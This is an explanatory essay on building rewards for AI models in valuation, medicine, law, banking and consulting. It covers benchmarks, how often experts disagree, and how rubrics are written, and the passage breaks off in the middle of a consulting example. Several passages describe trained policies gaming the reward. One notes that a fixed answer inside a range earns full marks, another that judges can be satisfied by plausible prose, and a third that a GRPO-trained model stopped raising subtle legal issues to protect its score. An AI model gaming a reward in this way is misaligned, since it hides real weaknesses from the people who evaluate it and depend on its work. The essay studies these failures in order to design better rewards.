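The first row mainly shows that the omitted companies resemble the others, because a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contains about 80% of the values used to build it. The later rows are more informative. A WACC altered by 2.94 points, enough to change a valuation drastically, still has a 42% chance of acceptance. The scoring range is probably somewhat stricter, because it also requires the value to be near the reference analyst's. Narrower industry ranges rejected more of the altered values but also more of the real ones, and only 56.3% of real values passed with the narrowest range tested.

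The group also recruited 55 people to do the agents' tasks without the 30-minute limit. The 12 senior analysts averaged 88.3 points, the 18 junior analysts 66.0 and the 25 finance students 43.2. Every senior analyst outscored every junior analyst. That ordering is good evidence that GAUGE measures something related to skill.

The human scores are hard to reconcile with the published rules. If coded items earn at most 60 points, a flawless workbook to which all 56 items applied would score 79, and dropping inapplicable items would raise that ceiling by only a few points. Yet the weakest senior analyst scored 83.8. One worked example mentions a coded item that could have earned the top grade, so the scoring software may not follow the rule as written. The comparison with the best agent, Claude Fable 5, is also puzzling. It passed more of the mechanical items than the junior analysts did (93%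 against 85.8%) and more of the judgment items (78% against 59.1%), and it triggered gates far less often. But it scored 53.4, while the juniors averaged 69.9 on the tasks they completed. Until someone explains these discrepancies, pass rates are a safer basis than scores for comparing people with agents.

The judge did better, matching the consensus of three experts 86.7% of the time in 460 cases, while the experts matched each other 89.4% of the time. Because the judge and the two top-scoring agents all come from Anthropic, Lu and colleagues repeated the grading of 96 workbooks with a judge from OpenAI, GPT-5.6-sol. The two judges gave the same grade on 73.5% of items. The OpenAI judge gave every agent a lower score, by about five points, but it produced nearly the same ranking and also put Claude Fable 5 first.

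Removing the judge's items changes the ranking of the agents considerably. Removing all four numerical items, including the WACC range, hardly changes it, even though the ranges are the most original part of the method. GAUGE could apply the WACC range to 801 of the 1,011 completed workbooks, but it could score the profit-margin item in only 270.

### What agents do well and badly

Lu and colleagues ran 24 agents on the same 48 tasks in July 2026. Every agent passed a larger share of the mechanical items, which test building the spreadsheet, than of the judgment items. The median gap was 26 percentage points. Senior analysts passed 92.5% of the mechanical items, about the same as Claude Fable 5, and 88.9% of the judgment items, 11 points more than Claude Fable 5. Junior analysts had a gap of 26.7 points, about the same as the typical agent.

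Where the grading item applied, 98% of workbooks correctly defined free cash flow, which is a textbook formula. Only 2% distinguished the investment a company needs to stay in business from the investment that would make it grow, a distinction that requires some thought about the particular company.

The agents' discount rates are also often round numbers. Of their reported WACCs, 40% were exact multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in a sample of professional workbooks. Yet the agents' rankings of companies by WACC correlated with the reference analysts' rankings at 0.36 to 0.42, similar to the 0.38 correlation between two analysts covering the same companies. Agents seem to rank companies by risk about as well as a second analyst does, but they less often work out a specific rate from a company's own circumstances.

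Models have improved since July, but the newer scores come from other tests. Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, a benchmark of financial research tasks, with 69.47% on November 19, 2026. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) is closer to valuation work. It gave 22 model configurations 21 assignments from private equity and investment banking, each of which takes a professional about 27 hours. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 57.6% of the experts' criteria, but its lead over the next three was not statistically significant.

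Hahn and colleagues describe much the same weakness as GAUGE does. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. In one lending task, they used an incorrect earnings figure to work out how much a company could borrow. In an acquisition task, moving the closing date would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Frontier models noted in several attempts that the buyer could choose the date, but they never used this to lower the price.

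### Training on professional valuations

GAUGE sets aside 200 companies for training. Lu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt two valuations for each of 150 of these companies. They kept 146 attempts that scored well on the coded checks, fine-tuned a model to imitate them, and tested the model on 15 tasks.

| Part of the score | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | +8.4 | +1.8 to +14.9 |
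| Assumptions | −4.9 | −8.9 to −0.6 |
| Total | −0.8 | −3.6 to +2.0 |

The model's valuations improved while its assumptions got worse, and its total score barely changed. In a separate experiment without any training, putting tables of typical industry assumptions in the prompt raised the score for valuation judgment by 4.0 points. Both gains came mostly from the items that GAUGE grades with its numerical rules. Lu and colleagues infer that the model learned from the data where professionals' numbers fall, but not how to arrive at them.

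That is a plausible reading, but the experiment was a weak test of whether judgment can be trained. It used only fifteen tasks. The selection favored clean spreadsheets, so an attempt with careless assumptions could get into the training set if its accounts balanced. The model that wrote the examples passed only 68% of the judgment items. Using the GAUGE score as a reward for reinforcement learning might have worked better or failed in new ways, but the study did not try it.

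Grading by range gives a reasoned estimate the same score as a lucky or lazy one, provided both fall inside the range. In the worked example above, a policy that answered 9% for every company in the industry would earn full marks on WACC each time. Answers that earn full marks can also produce very different valuations. With the perpetuity formula and 3% growth, a WACC at the bottom of the range gives a value 72% higher than one at the top.

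GAUGE relies on the judge to catch empty reasoning, using criteria about whether growth rates have a basis and assumptions have sources. Those criteria are probably the more valuable part of any reward for valuation work, but they are also the easiest part for a policy to satisfy with plausible prose.

### Common practice as a standard

Ranges drawn from professional practice also reflect the profession's mistakes. Green, Hand and Zhang (*Errors and Questionable Judgments in Analysts’ DCF Models*, 2016) examined 120 valuations by analysts at American brokerage firms and estimated that the median one contained three errors of theory or execution and four questionable economic judgments. Correcting the major errors changed the average valuation by between −2% and 14%.

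Some of the disagreement in the audit is surely error, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their data mix legitimate choices with differences in quality. They claim to show only that professionals use values inside the range, not that those values are correct. It's difficult to say how much of the disagreement would remain if someone corrected every workbook first. Errors of the size that Green and colleagues found could explain a fair part of a 25% gap in share prices. They are a less natural explanation when two analysts choose different betas because one looked at two years of share prices and the other at five.

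*Valuation Fundamentals* (Décaire and Graham, 2024) studied 78,509 analyst reports and found that their discount rates were unbiased predictors of future returns. Analysts' rates were therefore not systematically too high or too low, which is a reason to trust the middle of a range. The finding is little help in judging rates at the edges, or whether a particular rate suits a particular company.

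Isolated errors also distort a range less than they distort an answer key. One bad workbook among dozens barely moves the 10th or 90th percentile, but if that workbook is the answer key, models are graded against its mistake. *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, by a former hedge fund analyst, reports problems in 12% of the public questions in one finance benchmark, including reference answers that contradicted their own inputs. Neither method helps when most analysts make the same mistake. A model trained on the range would learn the mistake, and a model that avoided it could lose marks.

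Task writers can also prevent disagreement by fixing the assumptions in advance. The *MBABench-2.0* tasks come with the assumptions filled in and a guide to the house style, so that code can compare the agent's figures with known answers. The tasks are still hard. The best agent passed 16% of them, and a pass required both accurate figures and a well-built spreadsheet. The files for the sample task in *DeepFinance* similarly include the investor's own pricing framework, which helps explain why the reference solution recommends an offer of exactly $50.803 million.

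Fixed assumptions make the reward clearer, but somebody has to choose them. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a system for generating grading criteria, starts from the observation that a public benchmark imposes one standard on every institution. A bank that trained a model on its own standards instead would probably get a more useful assistant. The model would learn to apply the bank's view of the right growth rate or risk premium, but the people who wrote the standards would still decide what that view should be.

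## Medical and legal answers: how far experts agree and why they differ

Two analysts who value a company differently might still accept each other's work. The audit compared only their valuations, but a reward depends on how an expert would grade someone else's answer. There is plenty of evidence about such grades in medicine, much of it from HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025.

In HealthBench, each of the physicians' criteria for a reply is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the language model GPT-4.1 grades which ones the reply meets. Researchers have since trained models on these criteria too. To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians judge replies against 34 shared criteria, on matters such as asking for missing information and referring emergencies. HealthBench reports that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and with GPT-4.1 about as often.

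*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. It treats one reply judged against one criterion as a case, which gives 29,511 cases, nearly all with exactly two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases, clearly less than they would have by chance. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

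### Strict graders, hard criteria and everything else

Physicians might disagree because some are stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas tested this by splitting the variation in the judgments into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician is grading | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applies | 15.8% |
| Left over | 81.8% |

Differences in strictness between physicians matter little. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average says "met" about 7 percentage points more often, while a one-standard-deviation difference between criteria shifts that rate by 17 points. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points.

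Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgments of particular cases. That probably overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for the reply itself. If both physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference is also included in the remainder. How often pairs of physicians disagreed implies that real disagreement makes up about 60% of the total variance, still by far the largest part.

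Very little predicts where physicians will disagree. The criterion explains between 3.6% and 6.9% of the disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed reliably. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. Some physicians may also have been inconsistent in their own grading, but this could not be measured because none graded the same case twice. In one pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

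### Missing facts and medical ambiguity

For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had already labeled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation through a separate group decision. Some questions lacked information the user could have supplied, such as how high a child's fever was. Others were complete, but medicine had no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
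|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, with about 0.39 disputed cases for every undisputed one where information was missing and 0.15 where nothing was uncertain. True medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. The uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Physicians still agreed on 72% of the cases with missing information and disagreed on 13% of those with no uncertainty, so a case's label doesn't help much in predicting whether they will disagree on it.

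The physicians were judging whether a reply met a given criterion, not choosing a treatment, so their judgments do not show that medical questions rarely have several valid answers. Two doctors who would treat the same patient differently can still agree that a reply describes the evidence as mixed. Criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement rate of any group, at 19.2%.

The result suggests that some experts who seem to disagree are answering different questions. If a parent doesn't mention whether a feverish child is drinking, one physician may assume the child is and another may assume the child isn't. But the comparison was observational, and conversations with missing facts may also have had different criteria, such as whether the reply asked for those facts. Criteria about seeking context produced the most disagreement, at 30.0%.

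### What doctors write and what they accept

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, measured both what doctors write and how they grade. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria written by experts. Doctors wrote answers to 285 cases, and an independent group of doctors graded the answers. The average answer met only 10 of the 30 criteria.

Physicians agreed much more when they graded the same answers. Two groups judged replies from 11 AI models, and their agreement averaged 0.77 on the macro F1 score, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight and equals 1 for perfect agreement. So doctors can largely agree on whether an answer contains a point, even though few of them would have thought of it or considered it worth including.

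The low scores don't show that the physicians' answers were bad. Most of the physicians who took part in writing and scoring were residents, and a doctor may leave out a point because it seems obvious. But a policy trained to meet all 30 criteria would learn to write answers very different from those of practicing doctors. Those answers might be more thorough or just longer, depending on how much the extra points help patients, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

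Experts disagree about some answers even when they are only a word or two long. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians graded five models' answers to 200 of the questions, with the flashcard's answer in view. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers.

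Raw agreement of this kind flatters the graders when most answers are wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two physicians each reject 70% of answers. They would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so if they actually agree 84% of the time, their kappa is (0.84 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.62. The German physicians' average was 0.612. They agreed far less on how difficult the questions were, with a score of 0.208 on a similar measure.

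Philipp and colleagues also let graders abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models that graded the same answers abstained on at most 0.51% of them. The best of the nine, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the physicians' consensus almost as well as an individual physician did (a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709), but it never abstained. A training system that relied on it would therefore get a definite grade for every answer, including those a physician would have declined to grade.

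### When a court's decision is an uncertain label

Courts appear to provide the official answers that medicine lacks, and the JPO reward for Chinese criminal cases relied mainly on those answers. But *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) points out that the recorded outcome often depends on procedural choices. If the parties settle, nobody learns how the court would have ruled. If the loser doesn't appeal, nobody learns whether the judgment would have been reversed. If a court refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

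Steging and Zbiegień call this *label indeterminacy* and tested its effects on cases about the right to a fair trial at the European Court of Human Rights. Seven judges decide most of these cases, but a few go to a Grand Chamber of 17, the court's highest authority. The researchers wanted to predict the Grand Chamber's decisions. They had 191 of its cases and 5,902 from the seven-judge panels, so most of the cases had no Grand Chamber decision to use as a label.

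They tried nine ways to handle this. One accepted the panels' decisions and another discarded them. Others used the individual judges' votes, for example by averaging them, treating a single vote for a violation as enough to find one, or keeping only unanimous cases. All nine rest on assumptions that nobody can verify, and they produced very different models. For one ordinary case with a recorded dissent or split vote, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 under the single-vote rule and 0.02 when they kept only unanimous cases.

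The experiment can't establish which method is best, because the test set had only 34 Grand Chamber cases and results varied widely between training runs. But it does show that how uncertain labels are handled can determine what a model learns, even when the case texts stay the same.

### Whether hard cases have one right answer

Even if every case went to the highest court, lawyers could still ask whether the court was right. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether the law itself determines an answer. Steging and Zbiegień keep this dispute separate from label indeterminacy, which comes from gaps in the data, such as an unknown appeal result.

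The American legal realists doubted that rules determine outcomes. Karl Llewellyn argued in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision* (1950) that the accepted principles for interpreting statutes come in opposing pairs. For example, one principle requires a judge to apply plain language as written, while another permits a departure when the literal meaning would be absurd or would defeat the statute's purpose. Since a judge can legitimately cite either, the principles can't explain the choice between them. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a forerunner of the realists, described law in *The Path of the Law* (1897) as predictions of what courts will do. On that view, past judgments are the right training data.

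H. L. A. Hart took a middle position in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park settles most cases and plainly covers an ordinary car, but it leaves open whether a child's electric toy car counts. Its writers could not foresee every situation, and they never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than children's enjoyment. A judge has to decide that, and the law may permit more than one answer.

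Hart also argued that a court's final judgment can be mistaken, against the view that law is whatever courts decide. He compared the court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but players can still say it is wrong because the scorer is supposed to apply a scoring rule. A policy rewarded for predicting judgments would therefore learn the court's mistakes along with the law.

Ronald Dworkin argued that when the rules do not settle a case, judges are still bound by principles that are part of the law. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills did not exclude murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In *No Right Answer?* (1977), Dworkin argued that a legal claim can be true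 even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. On his account, a claim is true if it fits a better justification of the existing law than its rival does, and ties should be very rare in a developed legal system with many statutes and precedents.

The dispute matters less to reward design than one might expect. Dworkin's theory provides no test for the right answer that a program could run, or even one that would bring two experienced lawyers to the same result. The dispute does affect whether the minority view counts as wrong. If Hart is right about a particular hard case, refusing credit to the dissenting lawyer may be a false reject. If Dworkin is right, one of the two lawyers is wrong, but the designer still can't tell which.

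### Splitting a judgment into issues

Lawyers can agree closely when the grading question is narrow enough. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a dataset built from 24,406 Korean court judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues, with both parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each one. In a claim on an accident insurance policy, the top issue is whether the insurer must pay. Below it is whether the death was sudden, fortuitous and external, and below that, whether the person choked or instead collapsed because of an existing illness.

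A model receives the facts and the claim and has to predict the outcome with its reasons. It can earn 10 points:

score = 5 (if the final order is right) + 2 × (share of issues covered) + 3 × (share of issues covered and decided correctly)

Two independent groups of licensed lawyers graded answers to 44 of the problems. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually look for at least 0.67. Agreement between the GPT and Gemini models and the lawyers ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. The models' errors were mostly too lenient, such as accepting a legal concept that was similar to the court's but not the same.

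This is strong evidence that lawyers can reliably compare an answer with a judgment, but much weaker evidence that they agree about the law, because the court had already decided every issue. Lee and colleagues had also removed cases whose outcome was at the judge's discretion, such as a prison sentence anywhere between six months and two years. Half the points depend on the final order, so two graders could give similar totals while disagreeing about some of the smaller issues.

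The dataset also shows that a question can have many more valid answers when a grader checks more than the outcome. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that support the same point about fraudulent transfers of property, but each judgment cites only one or two of them. An answer key based on one judgment's citations would reject most of the other valid citations, so Lee and colleagues left citations out of the score.

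When Lee and colleagues used the score as a reward to train a small model with GRPO, its final orders and its conclusions on individual issues became more accurate, but it covered fewer issues. They suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle issues that might lead it to the wrong conclusion. The score's weights make this plausible. In a case with five issues below the top one, raising an issue and getting it wrong earns 0.4 points, while a wrong final order loses 5. Raising it therefore loses points on average if doing so makes a wrong order more than 8 percentage points more likely, even though a client would usually prefer to hear about the issue.

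### When a grader may rightly give two ratings

In all these studies, each grader normally had to choose one verdict, even if more than one seemed reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this hides *rating indeterminacy*, where the same grader could reasonably give more than one verdict. Suppose a criterion requires the reply to tell the parent when to seek urgent care, and the reply says to call a doctor "if she gets worse." A physician could reasonably mark this as met, because it gives a condition, or as not met, because it names no symptoms. This is different from disagreement between graders, because it can occur with only one grader.

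Forcing a choice loses information that no later analysis can recover. Imagine two panels of 100 physicians.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Only "met" is reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Only "not met" is reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 80 |
| Recorded as "met" if those who accept both split evenly | 60 | 60 |

Both panels produce the same record, even though 40 physicians in the first think "met" is wrong and nobody in the second does. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can infer graders' actual views from their forced choices only if the instructions specify how to choose when several ratings are reasonable.

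This can mislead anyone who selects a model judge by comparing it with people. Suppose one model rates both verdicts as reasonable but outputs "not met" when it has to choose, and another rates only "met" as reasonable. Scoring them against the second panel's majority verdict would mark the first model wrong and the second right, even though the first model's rating matches that of 80 physicians and the second's matches that of 20.

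Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a text was toxic or a summary was accurate. The standard method sometimes picked a model that performed up to 31% worse than the one they selected by allowing several ratings. That figure depends partly on assumptions, because the existing human data contained only forced choices and the researchers had to simulate how often people would also have accepted the other rating. None of the tasks involved professional medical or legal advice, though graders of such advice presumably find more than one rating acceptable at least as often.

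They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible, or asking graders to select every rating they consider reasonable. If a large set of forced choices already exists, it helps to collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their simulations, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete data. The "abstain" option in the German study was for physicians who lacked the expertise to judge, not for those who thought both verdicts were defensible, so it doesn't serve this purpose.

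### What a reward can do with disagreement

The obvious approach is to average the experts' votes. Suppose five physicians judge four replies to the parent of the feverish child, and GRPO uses the majority verdict or the average vote on each reply as its reward.

| Reply | Approve | Majority reward | Advantage | Average reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor today | 3 of 5 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.6 | +0.23 |
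| Wait until tomorrow, with a list of warning signs | 3 of 5 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.6 | +0.23 |
| See a doctor if you are worried | 4 of 5 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.8 | +1.15 |
| A dangerous dose of medicine | 1 of 5 | 0 | −1.73 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The average keeps more information than the majority verdict, but it also favors replies that nobody objects to. Here the vaguest advice is encouraged five times as strongly as either definite recommendation. An averaged reward for legal strategy could similarly teach a model to write memos that no lawyer could fault, whether they would sue or settle.

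Another option is to keep the whole distribution of expert votes until GRPO needs one number for each answer. A model judge could first predict what share of experts would approve, and the designer could then set a different threshold for each criterion. A reply about dosage might fail if even one physician in ten objected, while a legal strategy might pass if three lawyers in ten would recommend it. Guerdan and colleagues similarly argue that whoever uses the ratings should make the decision, since that person knows which mistake would be worse.

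A training system can also abstain by giving no reward where experts disagree. On HealthBench, that would discard 22.5% of the cases, many of them borderline cases where guidance would help the policy most. Abstaining may also make predictions more extreme, since keeping only the unanimous cases in the human rights experiment produced some of its most extreme predictions. Designers would also need several experts per case to identify disagreements, because most model judges rarely abstain.

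Supplying the missing facts is the only one of these options that might remove a disagreement instead of working around it. If it lowered the dispute rate for incomplete HealthBench questions from 28.0% to the 13.2% rate for clear ones, total disputes in the labeled cases would fall by about 31%. That is a much larger benefit than "3% of the variance" seems to imply, though it assumes that the missing facts caused the extra disagreement. But real parents leave things out, and a model trained only on complete questions would never practice asking for missing facts, such as whether the child is drinking.

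## Writing criteria for banking, legal and consulting work

The court's list of issues gave lawyers narrow questions they could agree on. For work that no court has ruled on, experts have to write a similar list, called a rubric, before any training, as physicians did for HealthBench. The experts still disagree, but earlier, about which criteria to include and how much each should count.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Handshake AI, has 100 assignments of the kind that junior investment bankers receive, such as building a spreadsheet model of a merger or preparing slides to pitch a deal. An assignment took bankers five hours on average and up to 21.

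### From a finished assignment to 150 criteria

A banker with at least two years of experience writes each assignment, basing it on a real job and wording the request much as a senior colleague once gave it. The banker then redoes the work using only the files and data tools that the AI agent will have, which shows that the assignment is possible. After an AI agent attempts the same assignment, the banker compares the two results and writes criteria for distinguishing good work from bad. A second banker reviews everything and sends it back until both are satisfied, and then two more bankers have to accept it.

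The finished rubrics average 150 criteria. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). Bankers re-examined every critical criterion to confirm that failing it would make the work unfit for a client. No weight is negative, so work loses points for a fault only if a criterion requires its absence.

### When bankers find different flaws

Before settling on rubrics, Lau and colleagues asked groups of bankers to grade one another's work and the AI's in their own words. Different bankers found different flaws in the same files, which is one reason the rubrics grew so long. Committees then struggled to agree on criteria, and their rubrics for similar assignments varied haphazardly.

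The researchers resolved this by giving the bankers three aids. A language model drafted criteria for them to adapt. Each category had a target share of the rubric, based on senior bankers' views of what matters, with the largest share for technical correctness. Each common type of assignment had a template in which the banker only had to fill in a key value, such as the company's debt.

These aids made the rubrics more uniform, but uniform rubrics aren't necessarily right. Two bankers who fill in the same template will agree even if the template leaves out something important. A stricter test would be to have two bankers separately write rubrics for the same assignment, then check whether both rubrics rank a set of deliverables in the same order.

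The exact weights seem to matter less than the choice of criteria. When the researchers made all the weights equal, widened the gaps between them, or tripled the weight of one category, none of the nine models they tested moved more than one place in the ranking. But those models differed widely in ability. Weights could matter more in training, where the answers compared all come from one policy and may differ on only a few criteria.

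Some criteria require conventions that another bank might not share. One slide deck lost points for using Netflix's red as its main accent color instead of the blue of a bank's house style. Lau and colleagues also found that models scored significantly higher when the request spelled out banking conventions and the expected layout. The rubrics therefore partly measure whether a model knows conventions that a senior banker would expect but not mention.

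### Phrasing, weights and accepted alternatives

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit rules for writing criteria. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,100 questions in law and finance. The 182 professionals who worked on it wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question. Every criterion has to test one thing, include all the information needed to grade it, and be clear enough that most readers would reach the same verdict. Together, the criteria should cover everything a perfect answer needs without penalizing the same mistake twice.

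Suppose a California company wants to stop its engineer from joining a competitor. "Analyzes the non-compete clause correctly" is a poor criterion because the grader has to know the law. "States that California law voids most non-compete clauses" is better because someone with no legal training can check it.

In PRBench, an expert gives each criterion a weight from −10 to +10 by first choosing one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a number within that level's range. Negative weights are for things a good answer should not contain, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the tax code. The expert words these criteria as descriptions of the fault, so marking any criterion "true" always means that the answer contains what the criterion describes.

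A criterion can also leave room for more than one good answer. Both benchmarks include examples.

| How the criterion allows alternatives | Example | What it may still wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| A tolerance | First-year earnings per share of about $2.70, give or take $0.05 (Lau and colleagues) | $2.90, from a different but defensible assumption |
| An equivalent method | A sensitivity table built with Excel's own tool or with equivalent formulas (Lau and colleagues) | Little, if the judge recognizes the equivalents |
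| A minimum number from a list | At least two of six listed ways to time payments (Akyürek and colleagues) | A sound method that isn't on the list |

The third example comes from a question about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets after a market shock without having to sell assets under pressure. Another criterion in the same rubric awards 10 points only if the answer names all four steps in a set, the last of which is to rotate the portfolio or sell assets. A sound plan that avoided asset sales entirely would lose all 10 points, the same as a plan with none of the steps. The criterion also fits poorly with the rule that each criterion should test a single thing.

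Experts who had not written the questions reviewed the criteria and judged 93.9% of them justified. This is good evidence that the criteria are sensible, but a reviewer could approve every criterion and still have written a different list, as the doctors' own answers in the Chinese medical benchmark suggest.

### Testing a rubric on good answers

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses far shorter rubrics. The benchmark, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks split equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each task has 1 to 10 criteria, averaging 2.93 in banking, 4.68 in consulting, 4.57 in law and 4.06 overall. The experts included only what they considered essential, so an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. The best agent in the January 2026 results passed 24.0% of the tasks and met 39.5% of the criteria in an average task.

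Rubrics can be short partly because the tasks are narrow. Most require a short message, and some require a single number, such as a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places. A grader can check that number in one step, even if it takes many steps to work out.

The expert who wrote each task also wrote a model answer and graded it by hand against the rubric. That would reveal a rubric that contradicts the expert's own answer, but not whether other good answers would fail it. Vidgen and colleagues therefore had other experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch, which is a much better test of whether a rubric is fair. They found minor problems with the prompt, rubric or data in 10% of these tasks and made corresponding fixes across the whole set.

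Longer projects need a further check that the agent can complete each stage using only the material it has received by then. Otherwise, a criterion might penalize the agent for not knowing something the client has not yet mentioned. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) required experts to make this check for 11 reconstructed professional projects in which new documents and client feedback arrive as the work proceeds.

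Even a fair rubric needs a judge that applies it as experts would.

| Benchmark | Criteria per task | Judge and experts | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | 1 to 10 | 98.5% agreement | – |
| Lau and colleagues | 150 on average | 88.2% agreement, kappa 0.76 | 84.6% agreement, kappa 0.69 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 10 to 30 | kappa 0.60 | kappa 0.59 |

The tasks and samples differ too much for a strict ranking, but the judge did best where the answers were shortest and the criteria narrowest.

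The banking judge is an agent running Gemini 3 Flash, which can open a spreadsheet and inspect its formulas. Two bankers graded 1,356 criteria across 13 assignments, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched the settled verdicts more often than the two bankers matched each other. That comparison slightly favors the judge, because it was measured against verdicts that a third person had already corrected. The two bankers matched those verdicts, which they had helped produce, 90.9% and 85.8% of the time. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one banker.

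Its mistakes were mostly lenient. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed and failed 6.7% of those they had passed. On criteria about following instructions, it passed 39.6% of those the bankers had failed. If these errors were random, then by the formula for *J* given earlier, a typical criterion would keep about 75% of its training signal, while one about following instructions would keep only 54%.

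### Planted traps in consulting work

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) combines task-specific and general criteria. Each of the 70 tasks has about 15 yes-or-no checks of its own. A consultant also scores every answer from 0 to 3 on the same five qualities: accurate data, rigorous analysis, relevance, correct execution and a usable format. The researchers had drafted seven general criteria, plus extra ones for each type of task, and an expert with more than 15 years in consulting reduced them to five. The researchers describe the yes-or-no checks as deterministic, but consultants entered the verdicts.

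An answer was acceptable if it passed at least 80% of its checks and averaged at least 2.5 on the five qualities, with no zeros.

| Agent | Checks passed | Average quality (0 to 3) | Answers with at least one zero | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 60.2% | 1.89 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 1.68 | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.6% | 1.55 | 41.4% | 12.9% |

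The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. On 45 of the 70 tasks, none of the three agents produced an acceptable answer.

Many tasks contain deliberate traps. In one, a company has to choose between a fixed shipping contract for $9.9 million and the spot market, where it also pays for fuel. A policy file lists fuel at $400 a ton, but only as a placeholder, and requires the agent to look up the current price. The spot market seems cheaper at the placeholder price, with a total of $8.19 million, but it would cost $9.97 million at the current price of $620, so the fixed contract is the better choice.

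This trap tests something that matters in real consulting, but the correct answer depends on the price of fuel. The two options cost the same when fuel is about $611 a ton, and Asthana and colleagues expected the market price to be between $600 and $650. At $605 a ton, a careful agent would correctly recommend the spot market. The criterion therefore has to give the right decision for each price, and the written solution does note that its answer assumes a price above $612.

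Only one consultant graded each answer. A second checked whether the grades were defensible and could correct them. Because the second consultant did not grade the answer independently, there is no way to measure how well graders agree or how much the results depend on who did the grading. The five quality scores also tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.60, so they probably measure only two or three distinct things.

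### A rubric that marks down a good answer

In another consulting task, an Indian maker of car parts is considering entering the EU market. It wants a 10% share within five years and, according to a note in the files, it can only export. The written solution puts the market at 435 billion rupees in 2031, which makes the target 43.5 billion. About 80% of sales are to carmakers, which sign long supply contracts, and the rest are replacement parts. The solution assumes that the company could win at most 5% of sales to carmakers and 15% of sales of replacement parts. That gives it at most 13 billion rupees from replacement parts alone, or 30.5 billion with sales to carmakers included. Both figures fall short of the target, so the answer is not to enter. Asthana and colleagues state that there is only one correct answer.

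The arithmetic is right, but the market shares are assumptions. If the company could win 9% of sales to carmakers, it would reach 44.5 billion rupees and meet its target.

Suppose an expert turned this solution into a short rubric with positive and negative weights, and a judge used it to grade three answers:

- **Answer A** makes the same revenue estimate as the solution. It advises the company to enter anyway, selling only replacement parts and aiming for 3% of the market.
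- **Answer B** advises against entering because of the carmakers' long contracts, but never estimates what the company could earn.
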